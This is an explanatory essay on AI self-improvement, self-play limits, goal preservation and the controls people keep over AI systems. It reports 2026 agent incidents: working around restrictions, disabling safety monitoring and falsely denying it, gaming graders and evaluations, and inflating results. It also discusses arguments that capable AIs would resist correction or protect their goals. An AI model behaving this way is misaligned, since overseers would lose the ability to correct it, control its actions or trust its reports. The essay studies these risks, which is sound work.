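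In one example, a company rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly, but forgets to reward them for carrying people. One day, all the cars stop. When the confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off down the motorway, where they can earn full reward with nobody aboard to disrupt them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that training in a simulator can be safe if a person can recognise harmful behaviour when shown it. The person would have to watch about 300 randomly chosen runs, and find no harm in any, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's runs are harmful. For a limit of one in a million, they would have to watch about three million. Some harm is also hard to see. The researchers imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and gradually makes them less intelligent.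 An observer might not notice this for a generation.

They called reinforcement learning in the real world categorically unsafe, because even the test runs could do damage. They were especially worried that a company would train a system on data, release it, and then let it keep learning from its interactions with users. Five years later, Silver and Sutton proposed something close to this.

However, their reassurance about learning from data covers only the training, not what people do with the trained system. A language model trained only to predict text can't change the text it learns from, but a developer can later connect it to the internet and give it a task.

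### The agents of 2026

Several developers have done this, and some of their agents have gone beyond their instructions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In one, an agent breached a government health data portal, as Information Age described in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

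Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

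The companies' accounts don't suggest that the agents were hostile to anyone. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their work. It also said it had no satisfying explanation.

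Over-persistence is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't count against Omohundro's argument. His chess robot isn't hostile either, yet it removes whatever stops it from playing more chess. An agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task is doing the same thing on a small scale. Gathering resources in case they prove useful later is much more ambitious, though, and the incidents are weak evidence for that.

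After weakening the monitoring, one of the agents falsely denied having done so, which fits the innocent explanation less well. A single case can't show whether the agent misreported its actions by mistake, as language models often do, or had learned that admitting a violation lowers its score. The second possibility would resemble the behavior of a late version of o3, which broke its promises when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

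The 19 cases also cannot show how common such behaviour is, because we don't know how many tasks the agents attempted or how many violations went unnoticed. None of these agents taught itself from nothing, so the incidents are better evidence about giving capable systems access to the world than about self-play.

Researchers could test the over-persistence explanation by placing the same restriction where it does not interfere with the task. An agent that is merely too persistent should leave the restriction alone, so if the agent still weakened its monitoring, over-persistence would not explain the behavior.

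## Whether self-improvement runs away or changes the goal

A goal that gives an AI system no reason to resist people while it is weak can give it one as it becomes stronger. The danger therefore depends partly on how quickly the system could make itself stronger and whether its goal would change in the process. If the goal could change, checking it beforehand would offer limited reassurance.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

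AlphaZero improves its weights while its learning algorithm stays the same. A language model that practises on problems it writes, as in Absolute Zero, also changes its training data. A system could go further and rewrite its own code or training method.

| What the system changes | What people usually keep fixed | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | The task, the score and the learning algorithm | How much each round of search or practice can add, and the best possible play |
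| Its training tasks or data | The learning algorithm and some way of checking answers | What the starting model can sometimes solve, and how reliable the answers are |
| Its code or training method | The test that decides whether a change is better | The cost of running experiments, and how well the test measures what people want |

Getting better at chess does not make AlphaZero better at designing learning algorithms, so its progress does not improve the way it learns. A system that gets better at AI research, however, may find its next improvement sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses the term for AI development that needs no human intervention.

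Even this kind of improvement doesn't have to run away. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a system's ability on some scale. If each later round adds half as much as the last, the total gain stays below 20 points. If each adds 10% more than the last, the 25th round alone adds almost 100. In general, if the first round adds g and each later round adds r times as much as the last, the total stays below g/(1 − r) when r is less than 1, and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. So improvement runs away only if further gains remain at least as easy to make as the system gets better, or come faster and faster.

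Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, draws a similar distinction. Its strongest example is AIDE², an automated research system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions. The improvements carried over to tasks it had not seen, but nobody had shown that the improved system was better at making the next improvement. As of September 2026, Huxiu found no public evidence of this for any other system either.

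### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that one could.

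As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected powerful AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky countered that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than earlier versions without using centuries of human knowledge about Go, and that a single laboratory had built it with a simpler design. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than any human in about two years. People had made those improvements, not the programs, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He granted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that humans had needed centuries to learn to play it.

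Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool that does extremely well on particular tasks, like sorting software. He thought broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, combine many tools in complicated ways, so finding one more was little evidence of how close anyone was to having enough. He had estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries.

That estimate now looks far too long. Hanson's expectation about complexity has also held up poorly, because language models use one fairly simple design for translation, programming, mathematics and much else. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post on the forum LessWrong that much of the argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models that used a standard design and a lot of computing power to beat many specialised programs.

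Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge has held up better. Language models gained broad abilities by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, a kind of resource AlphaGo Zero did not use. Self-play alone has not produced comparable breadth. Several companies have also built systems with similar abilities within months of each other, so no single system has left the rest behind.

It is less clear who was right about sudden jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, might qualify. But those models improved over several years, with more data and computing power and many smaller changes, so both men could cite them as evidence.

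AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple method can quickly overtake human experts when it gets exact feedback and can practise millions of times. Hanson mainly doubted how soon anyone would have such feedback for tasks outside games, which AlphaGo Zero could not show.

### Where self-training levels off

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, two mathematical versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 practised on questions for which the training method treated some of the model's own answers as correct. Their scores soon stopped rising. If language models could improve themselves as AlphaGo Zero did, the scores should have kept rising for many rounds.

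| Model | Average score at the start | After three rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.1 | 40.3 | Little gain, or a loss |
| 7 billion parameters | 45.3 | 50.6 | Little gain, or a loss |

Yu and colleagues suggest that errors in those answers built up from round to round. The same can happen in R-Zero when its majority vote is wrong. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because it scored every finished game by the rules of Go.

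A language model can also run out of useful things to practise. As it improves, it tends to write new problems in areas it has already mastered, and its high success rate on them can look like progress.

The variety of problems matters too. Yu and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 requests each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. DeepSeek-V4 scored highest, at 12.0. When the prompts drew on a whole set of example tasks, the score rose to 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the examples. So a model can invent a wider range of tasks than it is shown, but it seems to need examples to do so. The experiment didn't test whether training on these tasks would have prevented the plateau.

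A reliable checker removes the problem of wrong answers, but self-play may have another limit. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

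A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better when each model gets one attempt, because training has made it more reliable at A. But training has also removed its ability to solve B, which the original could occasionally do, so the original looks better with 200 attempts.

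Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this. Absolute Zero's models did better than the original models with few attempts at a problem but worse with many. The second difference was not statistically significant, so self-play may not have made the models any worse even then. Still, the researchers found no sign that self-play let the models solve problems that the originals couldn't.

The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't teach a solution to which the original model gives no probability, because training can strengthen a correct solution only if the model produces it at least once. In practice, a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so the limit is how rarely the correct one turns up. A model that makes a million attempts will probably never produce a solution that turns up once in a billion.

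This doesn't prove that self-play can't take a model beyond its starting abilities. AlphaZero began by playing at random and became far better than any human. A language model might make similar progress if it could find a series of problems that led gradually from ones it can already solve to ones it can't. Absolute Zero's task-setter is meant to do this, and Chae and colleagues confirmed that its questions became harder during training.

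But they also found that the model's answers became less varied, which gives it fewer chances to find something new. Updating the task-setter seemed to speed this up, since a model with a frozen task-setter kept more variety. Rewarding the task-setter most for problems that the solver gets right half the time did not help, and lowered final accuracy by 2%. These experiments used only two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and one method of self-play. Absolute Zero helped larger models more, so the limits might differ for the much larger models of 2026.

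### Experiments that take time

Silver and Sutton, who want AI to learn from its own experience in the world, argue that relying on this experience may also slow its self-improvement. AlphaZero could play thousands of games in a second, but a system testing a new drug would have to wait for patients to respond.

Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments and 70% on everything else. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the project would take 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it would go about 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than about 3.3 times as fast unless the experiments also took less time.

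The time experiments take is a real limit, but a better researcher may need fewer of them, or may run several at once. A system that improves its own software also doesn't have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment. It would still have to wait for training runs, which can take weeks and need expensive chips, but it could test many ideas on small models first. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore less reassuring about AI research, where runaway improvement would be most worrying, than about medicine or construction.

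### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

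Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

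Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

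Some commentators have extrapolated from these results. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fully automated AI research in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

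A year of AI research at twice the old pace produces two years' worth of progress. If the pace stayed there, five years would produce ten years' worth. If it doubled again every year, five years would produce 62 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). METR's estimate of the current pace is consistent with both scenarios. To tell which will happen, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and this has barely been measured. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate about runaway progress rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

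Anthropic nevertheless takes the possibility seriously. Its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but METR's findings suggest that it already had. METR thought the company might have crossed an early-warning threshold by July. METR also agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

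OpenAI's figures show that AI is much better at some parts of research than at others. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that required writing code to run finished models. OpenAI said that humans were "still central" to AI development.

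Researchers presumably choose tasks they think an agent can do, so the 46% may overstate what agents could do across research as a whole. The rise since March could partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. People also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to earlier company figures covered in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

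A harder test is whether AI can invent a new training method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The models had to find a method as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

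Neither model came close to matching the human method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the model's approach slowed training. Its improvement also seemed to come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. Two newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper still failed to match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

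The experiment tested one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, another early report, reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and notes that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can make a company's researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments, while people still decide what to try and whether it worked. That would speed up research a lot without causing runaway self-improvement. This would no longer be reassuring if AI also became good at those decisions, and the rapid improvement since March gives little reason to assume that this is far off.

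### Would the goal survive?

In AlphaZero, the scoring rule stays the same however strong the program becomes. A system that could rewrite itself might also be able to rewrite its goal, but there is a well-known argument that it would choose not to.

Omohundro's chess robot cares only about playing chess. If it could install an upgrade that would make it much more intelligent but also make it care about draughts instead, it would refuse. It would judge the upgrade by its present goal, and a machine that never plays chess is worthless for that goal, however intelligent it is. The same reasoning would lead the robot to protect its goal from anyone else who wanted to change it. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect most capable systems to behave this way.

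The argument assumes that the system can foresee how a change would affect its goal. Nobody can reliably predict this for a neural network today, and an AI that trained a successor would face the same difficulty as its human developers. The AI might accept some risk in return for greater ability. If a rewrite would make it twice as effective but has a 1% chance of replacing its goal with one it considers worthless, the expected value is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 times the current value, so it accepts. After 100 such rewrites, the chance that the original goal has survived is about 37%, even though each decision was sensible given the goal the system had at the time. If a rewrite would improve performance by only 0.5%, the same risk would not be worth taking.

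The argument also applies only to changes the system can choose. In ordinary training, a network has no control over how its weights are adjusted, as with the Qwen models that refused fewer harmful requests after Absolute Zero training. And an agent like the one that learned to run to the right in CoinRun probably has no representation of its goal that it could decide to protect.

Whether goal preservation is desirable depends on the goal. It would keep a well-meaning system well-meaning as it grew more powerful, but it would also give a system with a slightly wrong goal a reason to resist correction. Goal drift, by contrast, could spoil a good goal without anyone deciding to change it.

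### The Gödel machines

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program that would change itself only when it could prove that the change was worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its utility function, which assigns a value to how well things go. While one part of the program works on ordinary problems, another searches for a proof that

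expected utility if it makes the rewrite now > expected utility if it keeps its current code and goes on searching

If the program finds a proof, it makes the rewrite. The right-hand side already includes any better rewrite the program might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting would be worse.

This design strongly protects the goal, because the machine has to justify every change by its current utility function. It could replace that function only by proving that the replacement would lead to higher utility under the current one. But this also protects any mistakes in the function. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the score from the CoastRunners boat race could prove that it should circle in the lagoon instead of finishing the race.

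The demand for proof also makes the design impractical. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine might have to reject a useful rewrite because it couldn't prove the benefit. AI researchers can rarely prove in advance that a new training method will work better, so they test it. The proofs would also depend on the machine's description of the world, which could be wrong.

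The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proofs with experiments. It begins with a programming agent that runs on an existing language model. The agent edits its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming problems. The system archives working versions and picks from them which to modify next, including some that did not have the best scores. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to compare several attempts. The language model never changed, so the gains came only from changes to the code around it.

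Zhang and colleagues also reported that one version gamed an evaluation, scoring well without fixing the problem the evaluation was meant to measure.

An experiment can show that a change is useful when nobody could prove it in advance, but only by the standard of the test. Huxiu gives the early example of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981 that learned to insert false credits into its record of who had made its discoveries. AIDE² cheated less when its developers used hidden tests, but it did not stop. In all the systems Huxiu describes, people still set the goals and controlled the final evaluation.

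That may become harder as AI does more of the work because, as AISI points out, each generation would then do more to shape the next. An agent might write its successor's training tasks, choose between versions and report their safety test results. In Epoch AI's experiment, Claude Fable 5 repeated its training runs until chance produced a good result. If an agent did the same with a safety test, a successor with a worse goal could pass even though no system had tried to change the goal.

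## What people still control when nobody labels the data

Training a system without human answers removes only one of the ways people can influence it. They can still choose its objective, limit its actions, build its training environment, inspect it, stop it and correct it later. These controls are much stronger for some systems than for others:

| Control | AlphaZero | Absolute Zero | Language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning | Silver and Sutton's lifelong learner |
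|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Exact: win, draw or loss | Exact formulas, with answers from a code executor | Tests or graders, which the agent may game | A changing mix of measurements, steered by user feedback |
| Permitted actions | Legal moves | Short programs | Whatever tools the developer connects | Actions in the world over months or years |
| Training environment | A board and its rules | Puzzles the model writes | Tasks that developers choose or generate | Largely the world itself |
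| Inspection | Easy for games, partial for the network | Readable puzzles, but too many to read | Readable text and actions, partial for the network | Harder if it stops reasoning in human terms |
| Stopping | Easy | Easy | Easy, but past actions may be permanent | Possible, with fewer chances to step in |
| Later correction | Retrain; mistakes cost only games | Retrain with safety examples | Retrain once someone notices a problem | Built in, but dependent on feedback |

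People control AlphaZero more firmly than a language-model agent trained on an enormous amount of human writing, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. This is mainly because AlphaZero has an exact score and a short list of legal moves.

In Absolute Zero, people wrote the reward formulas, so they still controlled what earned reward, but they let the models write their own practice puzzles. Giving up control over the puzzles can still matter, and these models did refuse fewer harmful requests after training.

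A developer can stop a language-model agent by ending the program, but this won't recall an email the agent has sent or restore a database it has deleted.

A lifelong learner has no finished version to test. People can test a chess network and then use exactly that network, but a system that never stops learning could pass a test in March and behave differently in June. Silver and Sutton consider this adaptability a safety advantage because the agent could, for example, learn to work around malfunctioning hardware. But an agent with a mistaken goal might also learn to work around a restriction that people imposed.

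### Approval can reward flattery

Bringing human judgement back into training doesn't guarantee control either. Developers often train language models on human feedback, using people's ratings of the model's answers to make highly rated kinds of answer more common. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that such models can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear.

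Suppose that users' opinions are right 70% of the time, and that users always approve when a model confirms a correct opinion. When they are wrong, 60% prefer a model that agrees with them and 40% prefer one that corrects them. Users would then approve of a truthful model's answers 82% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4), and of an always-agreeing model's answers 88% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6). Training on approval would therefore favour the model that always agrees, even though it would be wrong in 30% of conversations.

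Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same preference more precisely. Raters who checked the facts would do better, at least on questions they could check. AlphaZero never had this problem because the rules determined the winner, whatever anyone thought of its moves.

### Where a language model's manners come from

Human data may also matter because it could give language models roughly human dispositions. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes how, when these models first learn from text, seeing a word come next makes them more likely to write that word in a similar context. They directly copy what they observe people doing. People who behave kindly in writing are not usually hiding a plan to betray someone, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either.

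A system that learns only from reward does not inherit this. Byrnes imagines someone watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful if they already want some, but watching doesn't make them want to queue or care whether Ahmed gets his. A reinforcement learner could likewise learn to understand people very well and use that knowledge only to get them to serve its own goals.

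Byrnes thinks that human brains also run on reinforcement learning, yet most people care about others. He attributes this caring to social instincts built into the brain's reward system. In principle, programmers could give an AI similar instincts, but nobody knows how to write them as a reward function. Training an AI to imitate humans seems to give it something like these instincts without anyone having to specify them.

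Byrnes uses made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof to show how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. On these figures, learning to predict text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and the later training only makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already produce.

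He expects this to change as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. In his simplified picture, a model that has only learned to predict text is mostly nice, partly grumpy or incoherent, and occasionally nice only until it gets a chance to betray people. Human raters can train away the grumpiness, but they can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart. Rewarding the model for results then favours whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating.

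In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that any AI able to go far beyond human knowledge would be ruthless by default. It would have to search for whatever actions achieve its aims. Because an undetected lie goes unpunished, that search would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

The results for OpenAI's o3 fit part of this account, because as reinforcement learning went on, the model responded more to what it inferred its grader would reward. But indifference to people does not by itself make a system dangerous, since AlphaZero is indifferent to us and has no way to hurt us.

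### Objections to the argument from imitation

One objection to relying on imitation is that human dispositions are not especially safe. A forum commenter in *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* points out that deceit, flattery, greed and power-seeking are human behaviours too, and that things have usually gone badly when one human-like mind was given far more power than anyone else. This seems right, and it limits how much safety we can expect from imitation. A model that acts like an ordinary person may be fine as an assistant but a poor choice to run a country. However, imitation would also pass on human limits, and no human has ever controlled all of humanity.

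A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post raised a more optimistic objection. Developers already train language models to have a particular character, and the commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this training would keep the models well-meaning even as they learned to pursue long-term goals. The commenter argued that people learn new skills without losing their values, partly because they interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have.

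Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a box, where they have to invent new sciences as humanity did. If they kept whatever ideas seemed right, errors would build up, so they would have to judge ideas by results. As they learned more this way, what they had learned from human text would make up a shrinking share of their knowledge.

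The commenter proposed continuing the character training throughout, keeping it at a fixed share of all training, such as 5%, even after a thousand years. That answers the point about dilution, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model's character was good. If they judged by appearances, the training could reward a convincing imitation of good character, much as it can reward flattery.

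Experience so far doesn't settle the matter. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought Byrnes out after noticing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become much more capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument, since he thinks today's models get most of their ability from imitation, but it also means the argument is hard to test until models rely much more on reinforcement learning. His estimate that 99% of their competence comes from imitating people was rough even in 2025, and reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training.

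If he is right, the designers of the planned superlearner would have to use its reward to supply what language models partly get from human writing.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

A system that learns without human data might also reach its decisions in ways people cannot follow, which would make it harder to inspect. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for familiar ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network.

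They tested a large number of concepts that a program can calculate exactly, such as whether a player is in check, has two bishops or could lose to checkmate on the next move. For each one, they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to work out the concept from the network's internal activity:

estimate = w · z + b

Here, z is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position, and w and b are numbers fitted to examples. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on new ones. Because a probe is simple, it should succeed only if the network has already mostly calculated the concept. Probes on an untrained network provide a baseline.

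Probes found many human chess concepts in the network. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 steps into a training run of one million, after which the probes improved quickly. Material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board, influenced the network's forecasts early, while king safety and mobility mattered later. By 128,000 steps, the relative values the network placed on the pieces were close to those in beginners' textbooks.

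So a self-taught system doesn't have to be completely alien. Chess probably explains much of this, since a player who doesn't know that a queen is worth more than a pawn will lose to one who does. The same reasoning gives less hope for human values, because an agent could understand what upsets people, which would help it in many tasks, without caring about it.

The study found the concepts mostly in the earlier layers, and most of the patterns found in later layers with another method remain unexplained. A probe can detect information even if the network doesn't use it.

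Separate training runs produced networks that played differently. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. One trained network gave one of them a probability of 92.8%, while another gave the same reply 5.5%. Inspecting one network may reveal little about another trained the same way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes find only concepts that researchers already know how to define. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people might not have:

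1. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger (or consistently weaker) along the preferred line.
3. They tested whether practising on examples of the pattern helped an earlier version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
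4. They removed another 27.1% of the remaining patterns because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
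|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain of six percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which would otherwise have lost the game.

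The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing a different one.

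A more basic weakness of the method as a way to control AI is that the researchers could find a concept and show examples of it, but couldn't fully say what it was. A grandmaster can use an idea without being able to state it, but someone checking whether a system is safe would want to know what the system was planning and why. The method also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so it reveals little about the rest.

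Schut and colleagues call interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, an open challenge, especially for complex concepts. Silver and Sutton think a self-taught system could find more efficient ways to reason than human language, but accept that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. Some of such a system's concepts might not translate well into words.

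### Correction by trial and error

People who can't fully inspect a system can still correct its behavior through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop." They train the agent, watch what it does, and if it does the wrong thing, turn it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. This would work on the CoastRunners boat, since its designers could change the reward to one for passing points along the course. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for some time and to make developers a lot of money.

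But he thinks the loop will eventually fail, because good planners prepare for obstacles, as someone does who packs a lunch because they expect the cafeteria to be closed. An AI that was good enough at planning, and wanted something its programmers didn't, would treat being switched off or retrained as another obstacle. It could prepare by giving the programmers no reason to intervene, and the loop would then seem to be working perfectly.

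Silver and Sutton think people can often fix a badly chosen reward bit by bit as its effects become clear, though success isn't guaranteed.

A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which people would notice 90, and each round of repair removes 80% of the noticeable ones. After three rounds, an average of fewer than one noticeable flaw remains, along with all ten hidden ones. Most users would be right to say the system is far better than it was. But hidden flaws have gone from 10% of the total to more than 90%, so their experience has become a poor guide to what is still wrong with it.

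The evidence so far favors Silver and Sutton's claim, because developers have fixed many bad rewards and no AI is known to have permanently escaped correction. But that evidence comes from systems that were mostly too weak to do what Byrnes describes, so it can't rule out the failure he predicts. His expectation that the change will be sudden is harder to defend, because systems that plan badly would presumably try to avoid correction before others could do it well, and some of them would get caught.

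Byrnes predicts that developers would train the visible attempts away, congratulate themselves and continue, but they could instead treat such an attempt as a reason to stop. One commenter on his post argued that timing matters most, and that the dangerous case is one where repairs stop working after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate safety research. Another doubted that companies would learn from early failures at all.

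Gradual repair works well for mistakes that people can see and reverse, and that the system doesn't prevent them from fixing. AlphaZero's mistakes meet all three conditions, but those of a lifelong learning system might not.

### Rewarding only steps that people can endorse

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, tries to prevent some of the failures that people would not notice. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that increase

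reward now + all expected later rewards

so a strange action can become common because it pays off many steps later. MONA trains the agent to increase

reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer, which could be a person or another model, estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task without seeing what it led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that looked sensible to the overseer in advance.

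Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was rewarded if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing those same tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were far too easy, for instance by giving them all the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

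With MONA, its rewards were lower and its programs were better. Both methods used exactly the same rewards, and in both cases the model sometimes tried the trick. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing easy tests also strengthened the earlier decision to write them. Under MONA, that later reward never reached the earlier step. (The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial.)

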